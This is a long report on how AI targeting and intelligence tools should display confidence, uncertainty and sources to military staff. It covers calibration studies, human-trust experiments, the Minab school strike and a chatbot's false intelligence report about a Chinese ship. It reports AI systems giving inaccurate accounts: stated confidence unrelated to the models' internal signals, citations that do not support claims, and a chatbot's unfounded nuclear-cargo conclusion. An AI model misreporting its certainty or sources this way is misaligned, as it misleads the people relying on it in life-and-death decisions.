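Software might label a vehicle as a launcher, assign it to an enemy unit, infer that the unit is preparing to fire, and recommend a way to stop it. If each step is right 90 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, all four are right only about 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴). A "90%" shown beside the recommendation may apply to the last step alone, assuming the earlier steps were correct.

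The errors may not be independent. If no two steps failed on the same case, all four would be right only 60 per cent of the time. If they always failed together, for instance because they all relied on one bad video, they would all be right 90 per cent of the time. As with accuracy, testers therefore have to score the chain's final judgement. Until then, the display should show the figure for each step, so that a commander can at least see how many uncertain steps the recommendation depends on.

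### How well language models state their confidence

A language model can give a confidence percentage for any statement simply by writing one. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, including trivia, law-school logic problems and reading comprehension. On average, the models stated 88 per cent confidence and were right 79 per cent of the time.

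The models, like people, were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In one test, they guessed the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and minimum age, and stated the probability that the guess would be within a certain number of years. US life tables supplied the true probabilities. For a margin of one year, the models stated 34 per cent on average when the true figure was 10 per cent. For a margin of 20 years, they stated 81 per cent when it was 92 per cent. This pattern would be a problem in a headquarters, where staff most need a warning on the hard questions.

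The correlation between stated and true probability was 0.94 for the five reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and 0.48 for the other six models. Those six also gave multiples of five 91 per cent of the time, so the difference between "85%" and "90%" from one of these models may mean little.

More recent models vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished four-way multiple-choice questions, asking each question three times. Some of the questions had answers that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. A random guesser who always stated 25 per cent confidence would be perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each scored 0.103, about the same as a human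 volunteer with internet access and a minute per question, who scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was among the newest. Nearly all of its stated confidence levels were either close to 25 per cent or above 80 per cent.

The Brier score also improves when a model gets more answers right, so this ranking does not measure calibration alone. The most accurate model was right 82.7 per cent of the time, yet a random guesser who claimed no knowledge still beat a third of the models. A fielding authority should therefore ask for calibration results for the exact model in the system.

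Small models need particular care, because a unit might choose one to run on its own computers when the network fails. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, output near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether or not their answers are right.

There are other ways to measure a model's confidence than asking it for a single figure. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models contain well-calibrated internal information about whether an answer is correct, but that the confidence they state is almost unrelated to it. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal signal greatly reduced the calibration error, but this requires access to the model's internals, which a military customer may not have. *Let the Model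 Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) does not need that access. It asks the model to spread its probability over several candidate answers, and this produced better confidence scores than asking for a single figure. The probabilities with which a model chooses its next word are a poor measure of confidence. Michael and colleagues point out that once a model has written "the answer is C" in its reasoning, it will choose C with high probability whether or not C is correct.

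All these tests used questions with known answers. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, argues that calibration and past reliability help least with plans, forecasts and assessments of enemy intent. A plan can fail even if it was the best one available, or succeed despite bad reasoning. This is a strong objection to labels such as "Option B, 90% confident", because nobody can later establish whether Option B was the best. The objection is weaker for forecasts with a deadline, such as "80% likely that the bridge can carry tanks by 06:00". Testers can check whether each predicted outcome occurred, and after a few hundred such forecasts they can build a reliability table. A planning tool should attach its percentages to outcomes that can be checked like this.

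### Do people decide better when they see confidence?

The US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Texas at Dallas ran two of the larger experiments. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) had 445 people predict facts about strangers, such as whether a student would pass a course. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's prediction, and some also saw how uncertain the prediction was. Seeing the prediction greatly improved accuracy. The uncertainty information added a small, barely statistically significant gain and did not measurably slow people down.

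These were nearly ideal conditions for a confidence display. The researchers used the correct answers to check that the uncertainty figures were good before showing them, which nobody can do in the field. Even so, the gain was too small to make most people more accurate than the AI. Only 7 of the 148 people who saw the uncertainty information were more accurate than the AI, compared with 2 of the 150 who saw the prediction alone.

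Confidence figures that don't match a system's accuracy do harm. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to say which city a photograph showed. Each person answered, saw the AI's suggestion with a confidence figure, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time for every group, but its average confidence was 60 per cent for one group, 70 per cent for another and 80 per cent for the third.

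| Average confidence shown | Gain in people's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 6.5 points |
| 70% (correct) | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 7.2 points |

When the AI was overconfident, people accepted more wrong advice, and when it was underconfident, they rejected more good advice. Only 26 per cent of those with the overconfident AI noticed the problem. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on their practice answers. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI recognised the fault, but many also lost trust in its predictions and rejected good advice, so their results did not significantly improve. An on-screen notice that "confidence figures may be too high" is therefore a poor substitute for correcting the figures.

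People can sometimes learn to make the correction themselves. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people each judged 50 times whether an AI was right, seeing only its confidence, and were told the answer after each judgement. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55 per cent in the first ten trials to 87 per cent in the last ten. When high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, 44 per cent of people failed to learn the pattern.

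This favours the launcher system, at least for its alerts. The second drone shows within minutes whether an alert was right, so after a few dozen alerts a watch officer could learn that those marked "90%" are right much less often than that. A planner who receives one forecast a week and learns the outcome a month later can't learn this way. The experiment was also unusually easy, since someone who had worked out the pattern could have judged correctly 97 per cent of the time.

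Other evidence is less encouraging. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not*, participants chose unmanned vehicles for missions with help from an automated adviser that was right 75 per cent of the time. The task's designers had consulted Australian defence staff. Participants used the adviser more accurately when they could see how it had reached its recommendation, but seeing its confidence did not help. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that, in a question-answering task, confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to the AI's answer, but the quality of its explanation mattered.

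A confidence figure can influence people even when it does not improve their decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that about 200 participants were slightly more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high. A commander could therefore receive the system's confidence twice, once from the screen and once through the confidence of the officer who read it.

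These results support showing calibrated figures, because doing so helps slightly and takes little time. They do not support counting a confidence display as a major safeguard. Most participants were members of the public recruited online, and trained staff in combat might use the figures better or ignore them.

### Percentages, words, ranges and sets

Staff can quickly read a percentage on the launcher alert and compare it with the commander's limit for review. But "32%" looks equally precise whether it comes from thousands of checked labels or from a language model's guess. British intelligence analysts use words partly because, as the UK government explains, most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, so a number would suggest too much precision. This concern applies to a language model's judgement of enemy intent, but much less to a classifier with a long record of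 known results.

Words are familiar to staff and easy to pass on by radio. But on both the American and British scales, a 32 per cent chance is "unlikely". A watch officer who reads "unlikely to be a launcher" may not send the drone, even though the brigade built the system to provide such alerts. Words also remove differences that matter, since the American "unlikely" covers both 21 and 44 per cent.

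A range can show how firm an estimate is. If 95 of 293 alerts were right, and the alerts were independent, the long-run share of correct alerts probably lies between 27 and 38 per cent. Ranges suit times and places particularly well, such as "the convoy will arrive between 04:00 and 06:00", as long as the display also gives the probability that the range is right. The extra detail may not help when the estimate is itself a probability. Marusich and colleagues compared single figures with distributions and two kinds of graphic in their second experiment, with 600 people, and found no significant difference in accuracy or speed. This favours the simpler display when users are under time pressure.

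The software could also list every answer that remains plausible. Conformal prediction is a method for building such lists so that they include the right answer at a chosen rate. Suppose the brigade's classifier named the type of each vehicle, and the engineers wanted lists that were right at least 90 per cent of the time:

1. They run the classifier on 99 vehicles of known type that it did not see in training.
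2. For each vehicle, they subtract the classifier's score for the true type from one. A large result means that the classifier gave the right answer a low score.
3. They sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For each new vehicle, the system lists every type with a score above 0.15, which is one minus 0.85.

If the scores for a vehicle are 0.80 for launcher, 0.12 for fuel lorry and 0.08 for crane, the list contains only "launcher". If they are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, the list contains all three, so the watch officer can see that the system is unsure and which possibilities to rule out. The method works even if the raw scores are badly calibrated.

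The guarantee is an average over all vehicles, and it may no longer hold if new vehicles look different from those used for calibration, for example because of snow or a new kind of netting. The average can also hide failures on the cases that matter most. If launchers make up 1 per cent of traffic, software that never listed "launcher" could still include the right type 99 per cent of the time, so the engineers should calibrate launchers separately. Medical researchers have found a similar problem. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2026), a standard version of the method met its overall target but missed it on difficult images, and gave more than one answer for only 10 of 17,778 images. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), on screening for eye disease, also warns that reaching the target rate does not guarantee a reliable prediction for an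 individual patient.

A list of possible answers can help people make a judgement. Cresswell and colleagues gave 450 people one of three tasks. Participants had no help, a list of three answers every time, or a conformal list, whose length varied. They were more accurate with conformal lists than with fixed ones on all three tasks. In judging the emotion in online comments, for example, they scored 59 per cent with conformal lists and 55 per cent with fixed ones. The lists did not consistently make people faster. On two of the tasks, the software's first choice alone was more accurate than people who had its help.

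Long lists lose much of the benefit. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, had 600 people label images from 1,000 categories. On hard images of the kind the model knew, people were right 74 per cent of the time with shorter lists and 53 per cent with longer ones. On easy images distorted with effects such as blur and snow, they were right 80 per cent of the time with lists and 90 per cent with a single answer and its score. Lists worked best on hard, distorted images. People took slightly longer overall with lists than with a single answer.

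*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) cites earlier work in which people were more accurate when they had to choose from the list. A headquarters should be wary of imposing this restriction, because an enemy may field a decoy that fits none of the system's categories.

None of these experiments reproduced a watch officer's workload, so the choice of format under pressure is still partly a judgement. A single figure with its record suits the launcher alert, because the officer has one routine decision to make. The screen could show "Launcher: 19 of the last 60 alerts like this were right", which gives the probability and the amount of evidence. A short list suits the analyst who has to identify an unfamiliar vehicle and can look at the image again. If the list contains more than a few types, the display should show "type unknown" first and let the analyst open the full list.

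## Showing what the system does not know

A watch officer who sees "launcher, 32%" can estimate how often such alerts are right, but cannot tell why this one might be wrong. The video may be blurred, the training data may have lacked vehicles of this type, or the launcher may have driven away since the drone passed. These doubts need different remedies. A second drone helps with blurred video, but does not correct a false entry in a target database. Some doubts never affect the figure, because the software calculates it only from the data it receives.

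### Seven ways a judgement can be wrong

| Source of uncertainty | How to detect it | How well detection works | What the commander should see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance variation: launchers and lorries look alike at this range | Compare past labels with known answers | Well, if conditions match the tests | How often such labels were right in these conditions |
| Lack of knowledge: few launchers of this type in the training data | Train several models and compare their answers | Moderately, since the models can share an error | "Few examples of this type" |
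| Unfamiliar input: snow, or a new kind of netting | Measure how much the image differs from the training images | Well for large changes, poorly for subtle ones | "Unlike the test footage", without a percentage |
| Old data | Compare the date of observation with how fast the object can change | Very well, if someone recorded that date | The age of the oldest fact the decision depends on |
| Gap in collection | Compare what the search covered with what matters | Well for known gaps only | What nobody looked at |
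| Conflicting sources | Compare the sources before merging them | Well within connected systems, not at all between unconnected ones | Both reports, not their average |
| Enemy deception | Use another kind of sensor, or watch the object for longer | Poorly against a good decoy | Which checks for a decoy nobody has made |

The third column is a rough guide, since results depend on the sensor, the ground and the enemy. Even chance variation depends on conditions. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data from 2024 put Maven's accuracy at about 60 per cent overall, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy was below 30 per cent. These figures are now old.

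Engineers can separate chance variation from lack of knowledge by training five models on the same data from different random starting points. Suppose all five give a 70 per cent chance of a launcher for one vehicle, but give 95, 90, 80, 60 and 25 per cent for another. The average is 70 per cent in both cases. The first vehicle's image is ambiguous, and more training on similar images would not help much. For the second vehicle, the 70 per cent is unreliable because the estimate depends heavily on which model the engineers happened to install.

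If pᵢ is the probability from model i and p̄ is the average, the total uncertainty splits into two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ

The total is 0.21 for both vehicles. The last term, disagreement between the models, is zero for the first vehicle and 0.065, about 31 per cent of the total, for the second. But the models can agree and still be wrong. If the training data contained no launchers under netting, all five might classify one as a lorry with high confidence.

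Unfamiliar inputs are also dangerous because a classifier with two labels has to divide 100 per cent between them, even when the camera shows a machine that fits neither. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, with a stated confidence of 90 per cent. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

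Engineers can detect unfamiliar inputs by using the list of numbers that a model computes from an image before it selects a label. They measure how far the list for a new image lies from the lists for the training images, and set a distance beyond which the detector issues a warning. Suppose they choose a distance that 5 per cent of familiar vehicles exceed. If 1,000 vehicles pass in a day and 10 have a new kind of netting, the detector might catch 8 of the 10, but it would also flag about 50 familiar vehicles, so only about 14 per cent of its warnings would be right. If the netting barely changed the image, the detector might catch only one or two of the 10.

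How quickly data go out of date depends on what they describe. If launchers stay in one place for 30 minutes on average, and are equally likely to leave at any moment, a launcher filmed ten minutes ago has a 72 per cent chance of still being there. After an hour, the chance is 14 per cent. A building's coordinates usually stay correct, but its use can change.

An empty map can mislead when part of the area has not been searched. Suppose drones have covered 70 per cent of an area, and the system finds 95 per cent of the launchers they film. If one launcher is hiding in the area and is equally likely to be anywhere in it, the search will miss it about a third of the time. The map should therefore show unsearched ground in a different colour from ground where the search found nothing.

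Averaging hides conflict in the same way. If one source gives a 95 per cent chance of a launcher and another gives 5 per cent, the average of 50 per cent looks like ignorance, even though one source is badly wrong. Deception is even harder to detect, because a good decoy produces a familiar, recent and consistent image. Automatic targeting can also miss concealed targets. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that it finds less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged.

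### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli campaign against Iran, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab, according to the Associated Press reconstruction in 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026). Death counts range from just over 150 to more than 175, and most of the dead were children. The school, which had its own website, stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its perimeter. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016.

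The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility for the Iran school strike. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that President Trump said on 24 June that he did not think the United States had done it, and that in July a Pentagon official would say only that the investigation was continuing. Admiral Cooper had testified in May that the case was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base. In March, Central Command declined to comment on whether AI had played a role (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). CNN later reported that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

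Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from unnamed officials. They told the Los Angeles Times that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises that report. Its headline refers to a note identifying a school, but its text describes only a note of changes. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the database, which still listed it as a military facility. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

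Two optional checks might have caught the error. The first, target vetting, tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Central Command did review its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that included vetting. In the second check, computer vision software compares old and new satellite images. Reviewers can request this comparison if they notice an anomaly in the last day or two before a strike, but a false record that looks plausible gives them no anomaly to notice. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) found it unclear whether anyone had requested the comparison.

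Nobody has publicly established what Maven contributed. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a preliminary Central Command assessment that the site was added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but also calls AI's role unclear. Albergotti's sources thought the compound probably came from a list that people had compiled over decades. Both accounts could be true if software drew up the day's strike list from the older one, but no public document confirms this.

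*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) describes a September Bloomberg report in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review listed overreliance on Maven among several preventable failures. Some Central Command staff had reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. That detail comes from *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a summary of Bloomberg's work published in a newsletter openly hostile to the administration. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

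The opposing view is that people caused the strike. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed "human error in wartime". Albergotti's sources agreed, and he argues that AI could have prevented the deaths, because a closer look at satellite images or an internet search would have revealed the school. The evidence supports blaming people for the outdated record, because they had the information and did not update it.

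It does not explain why nobody caught the false entry before the strike. Staff prepared the first day's targets with Maven, which cut the work on each target list from hours to minutes. The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's civilian harm team from ten people to one, and Bloomberg's sources said that nobody from the team reviewed the site. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking only whether AI misidentified the school is too narrow, because the software is part of a larger targeting system. If staff wrongly believed that Maven checked the age of records, their mistake was human, but a display listing the checks nobody had made could have corrected it.

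### A false record, correctly processed

Such a strike can happen without any software malfunction. Suppose a program matches a building in a new image to a database entry with 99 per cent confidence, and the figure is well calibrated. The figure is the probability that this is the building in the entry, and does not account for the chance that the entry is out of date.

If 1 in 100 such sites changes use each year and nobody updates the database, about 7 per cent of seven-year-old entries are false. The probability that the program has found the right building and that the building is still military is then about 92 per cent (0.99 × 0.99⁷). In a list of 1,000 targets, about 68 would have false entries, and the program could show "99%" for all of them. Better matching would not correct those entries, and would make missiles more likely to hit the buildings they list.

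Ordinary tests can miss errors in the database the software uses. If testers take the correct answers from the same database, they will count a match to a false entry as a success. They need a sample of sites that someone has checked independently, through recent imagery or reports from the ground. Comparing the records with this sample would give an error rate for the records, which staff could show beside the software's confidence.

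Dates can also mislead. An entry that someone copied into a new target list last week may carry last week's date, even if nobody has looked at the building for years. The system needs separate fields for when someone last edited the entry, last observed the site and last confirmed its use. Minab was reportedly reviewed several times without a correction, which shows why a "last reviewed" date is not enough.

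A correct label can also omit information that a commander needs. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, who said that they were farm labourers going home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. Even if his account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle. The label did not identify the occupants, and a display could have listed their identities as unknown.

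### What has changed in Maven

After Minab, Palantir added functions to re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for facts that would disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers had missed. Maven is meant to do this before it makes a recommendation, according to *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026). Erfan thinks the change was made to fix the gap that investigators had found. That is plausible, but adding a safeguard after an accident does not show that the company caused it.

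Public accounts of the new functions give no error rates. To measure them, testers could plant false entries among true ones and count how many the software finds. Suppose 130 of 13,000 entries are false. If the software catches 80 per cent of them, it will miss 26. If it also flags 5 per cent of the true entries, staff will have about 640 false warnings to examine, and under pressure they may start to dismiss warnings.

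The software can compare only the sources it can reach. It would still miss a note in an unconnected tool, although new imagery or a public map might reveal the same change. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that they hoped for automatic checks against services such as Google Maps, with people reviewing any anomaly. Such checks could work for a school with a website, but would be much less useful for a clinic that opened last month in a village without internet access.

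Later reporting has added little about Minab. In October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Investigators who ran the Minab entry through the present system would therefore learn little about what the February version did, and would need the old software and its logs. By November, Palantir was making civilian protection part of its pitch, according to Time's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026), so test results for the new functions matter more to any buyer.

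### An example display

For the invented launcher system, the first screen could look like this:

```
POSSIBLE LAUNCHER, farm track north of river            14:20
Chance: about 1 in 3 (19 of last 60 such alerts were right)
Approved use: sending a second drone. Not for firing.
```

SOURCES
  Drone video              today 14:14       6 min old
  Foot patrol              today 13:30       50 min old
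  Estimate that 1 vehicle
  in 100 is a launcher     yesterday 18:00   20 h old

CONFLICT             Patrol saw a fuel lorry on this track
NOT LOOKED AT        Far side of vehicle
                     Heat image (camera fault)
LEADING ALTERNATIVE  Fuel lorry under netting
WOULD CHANGE THIS    Toward launcher: launch rails
                     Toward lorry: hoses or a fuel tank
```

The 1 in 3 chance excludes the patrol's report because the brigade has no tested method of combining the two. The display shows the conflict separately instead of adjusting the figure by guesswork. The last two lines describe what the drone's pilot should look for, so that the second flight can settle the question instead of producing another picture of netting.

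Software can fill in the dates and the camera fault, but the leading alternative takes more care. The classifier has only two labels, so "fuel lorry" has to come from a second model or from a list of the vehicles that the classifier most often mistook for launchers in tests. If neither supports an alternative, the line should read "none identified", which does not mean that there is none.

### Do caveats overload commanders?

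Officers may object that they already have too much to read. If 40 alerts arrive in an hour, each with 12 caveats that take five seconds to read, the caveats alone take 40 minutes. Three caveats per alert would take ten minutes. A caveat that appears on every alert, such as "imagery may be out of date", also does not help anyone choose between alerts, and staff will learn to skip it.

But omitting caveats is also dangerous. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford University, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to brief the uncertainty in their data. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while knowing less about where the data came from.

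A better rule is to show only what could alter the decision. Suppose the commander sends a drone to any alert with at least a 10 per cent chance of being right. The launcher alert's 32 per cent chance would fall to 4.5 per cent if launchers were 1 in 1,000 vehicles instead of 1 in 100. An outdated base-rate estimate could therefore change the decision, so the first screen should show the estimate's age. The type of launcher does not affect the decision yet, so the two possible types can stay in the full record, where an analyst can open it.

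The same alert would need a different screen if someone proposed to fire. The date of the last check for civilians in the nearby farmhouse is irrelevant to a drone flight, but it could rule out a strike. The software therefore needs to be told which decision the user is considering. If it hasn't been told, it should show the caveats for the most harmful decision the user has authority to make.

Filtering also has a weakness, because someone has to decide in advance which doubts could matter. A designer who assumed that military compounds rarely change might hide the age of every entry for a fixed site, including entries that were wrong. Showing everything avoids that mistake, but only if people read it. The first screen for any possible strike should therefore always show when someone last confirmed what the target is and which checks nobody has made. If the reporting on Minab is right, this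 would have shown that nobody had confirmed the site's use for years and that no civilian harm specialist had reviewed it.

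## Showing the reasons and sources behind a judgement

The launcher display shows the watch officer how old the video is and what nobody has looked at. An officer who doubts the alert will also want to know why the software reported a launcher. Screens often offer an "explanation", but that word can mean three things.

Provenance is the record of which sources and processing steps produced a judgement. A rationale is the reasons a system gives for it. The factors that drove the output are the parts of the input or the training without which the software would have reported something else. These three can differ. For example, a chatbot might receive a ship's cargo list and a radio intercept and write that it relied on the cargo list, when its answer came mainly from news stories about similar ships in its training data.

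### What a reader can check

| | Classifier | Language model | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | The image, camera, time and model version | The question and the documents the software fetched, but not what the model learned in training | Yes, if the software logged them |
| Rationale | None, unless a second program writes one | Text the model writes before or after its answer | Its facts and logic, but not whether the model really worked that way |
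| What drove the output | Parts of the image that change the label when covered | Passages that change the answer when removed | Partly, by running the software again |

Provenance is simple for the launcher classifier, because an analyst can open the logged frame. The classifier gives no rationale, since it only turns pixels into scores. If the screen shows "long rails visible on the truck", a second program wrote that text from the same picture, and the text may be unrelated to how the classifier chose its label.

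To find out which parts of an image led to the label, engineers can cover one part at a time and run the classifier again. Suppose the score for "launcher" is 0.80. Covering the rails lowers it to 0.75, and covering the trees behind the truck lowers it to 0.30. The classifier is relying mostly on the trees, perhaps because most launchers in its training footage stood beside trees. However, the grey square used to cover part of the image may itself lower the score, because a grey square in a field is an unfamiliar input.

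Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, showed how useful this kind of test can be. They deliberately trained a bad classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. Of 27 graduate students who saw its predictions, 10 trusted it. After they saw which parts of the images the classifier had used, only 3 did.

Heat maps, which colour the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's output, need testing before anyone relies on them. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained model's parameters with random numbers, and some heat-map methods still produced much the same map. Such a map would outline a truck in an image even if the classifier had learned nothing about trucks.

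A language model's output is harder to trace to its sources. Software can log every document it fetches for the model, but nobody can look up which training documents influenced a given sentence. The model generates the references in its answer along with the rest of the text, so they are not a record of what it used. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) found that about a quarter of the citations from four early AI search services did not support the sentence they accompanied. Newer models may do better, but a reader still has to open the cited passage and check that it contains the claim.

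Engineers can also remove a document and ask the question again several times, because answers vary between runs. If a chatbot still reports nuclear components without the cargo list, the list was not the reason for its answer.

### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, broke the story of such a report for CNN on 18 September. It had circulated across the US military in the spring, during the war with Iran. Their four sources are unnamed, and the public knows of the episode only through them. Two summaries of CNN's story, Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, and Menon, in *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China*, give this sequence:

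1. Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, supplied intelligence related to the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo.
2. A Special Operations Command analyst asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report.
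4. The report circulated, and US forces prepared to intercept the ship.
5. Officials examined the intelligence more closely, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation.

Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes a CNN story in which two of the sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said that aircraft were already in the air. One source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war".

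From the third step on, the machine's part was no longer visible. Until then, the analyst at least knew that a chatbot had identified the cargo. Afterwards, commanders had a document in the format they associated with an analyst's work, which, Schuler writes, apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional product. The formatting software could have had this effect without making any error of its own.

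Some of the record of sources may have been lost one step earlier, when the chatbot merged the manifest intelligence, the intercepts and the open-source material into a single conclusion. Unless the chatbot also showed which passage mentioned nuclear components, the analyst could not have told whether they were a reported fact or the chatbot's guess. An "AI-assisted" label on the final report would have revealed the chatbot's involvement, but not where the claim came from.

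CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying or whether the cargo posed a threat. It did not identify the chatbot, which may have been a commercial product or one built for the government. Keating notes that the story does not explain exactly how the analyst used the AI or how officials eventually found the error. The published accounts mention no reviewer between the analyst and the commanders, though there may have been one. They also leave unclear which command released the report, since Menon describes Special Operations Command Pacific as the source of the original intelligence, while three US senators later wrote that it disseminated the false finding.

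These gaps matter because different faults could have produced the same false sentence. The manifest might have listed vacuum pumps, which have both civilian and nuclear uses, and the chatbot might have assumed the nuclear one. It might have confused this ship with another in the intercepts. Or it might have invented the components without any source, which is what people usually mean by a hallucination. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls the error a hallucination, but the public evidence does not rule out the other two faults. Better instructions on dual-use goods would help with the first fault but not the third.

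The analyst failed to catch the error. One could argue that this was the real failure, and that careless analysts sent false reports long before chatbots. But if several analysts have made the same kind of mistake, disciplining one of them will not prevent the next. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources described comparable earlier errors and warned that the military has no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in target identification.

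### What US agencies require on the label

The directive on analytic standards that sets American analysts' probability terms also requires them to describe the quality and credibility of their sources and methods, and to separate the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements. A companion directive from the same office, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (2015), requires them to cite those sources. An analyst who followed both directives in the ship case would have had to find a passage to cite for the cargo. But both directives date from before chatbots, and neither created a standard label for conclusions reached by software.

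The White House came closer in 2024 with its *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, which accompanied National Security Memorandum 25. It required agencies to warn readers when the intelligence analysis they disseminated was based solely on AI outputs. The word "solely" left a large gap, because an analyst who had chosen the question and supplied the intelligence could reasonably have said that the ship report was not based solely on AI. The administration has since revoked the memorandum, a decision the senators criticise in their letter, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026).

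The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has the clearest known practice. In 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then its director, announced a template that goes around every AI-generated product and carries the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). He said that no human hands take part in producing or distributing these products, Breaking Defense reported. He suggested that his agency was the first of the 18 in the US intelligence community to apply such a label routinely. He stressed that the president, the defense secretary and combat commanders need to understand the label, according to ExecutiveGov.

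The label is accurate and easy to apply, because software adds it to everything an automated process produces. But it marks only products that no person has touched, and a person handled the ship report partway through. On Whitworth's description, the report would probably have gone out without the template. Mixed work like this is also harder to recognise, because readers who see an analyst's name assume that the analyst did the reasoning.

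An AI label is more useful when it is attached to a specific claim and distinguishes "AI identified the cargo" from "AI corrected the spelling". If every report that AI has touched carries a warning, and analysts use AI to correct grammar in nine reports out of ten, commanders will learn to ignore the warning. A label on the whole document is also easy to lose when someone copies one sentence into a morning briefing.

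Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons want inspectors general to investigate the ship and the Minab strike, and to determine whether other failures went undisclosed. Their letter also asks for standards that ensure "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No standard can guarantee that, just as none has ever kept human errors out of intelligence. A more realistic standard would let readers find out within minutes which conclusions came from software and what supports them. Even that would be a change, because CNN found that organisations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output.

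### Do explanations help people decide?

The US Army has studied for over a decade what an automated adviser should show its operator. Its research laboratory published a model by Chen, Procci and colleagues in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency* (2014), where "agent" means any software that advises or acts. The model has three levels. For software that recommends a route to a convoy, they would be:

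- **Level 1:** what the software is doing and proposes, such as "take the northern road".
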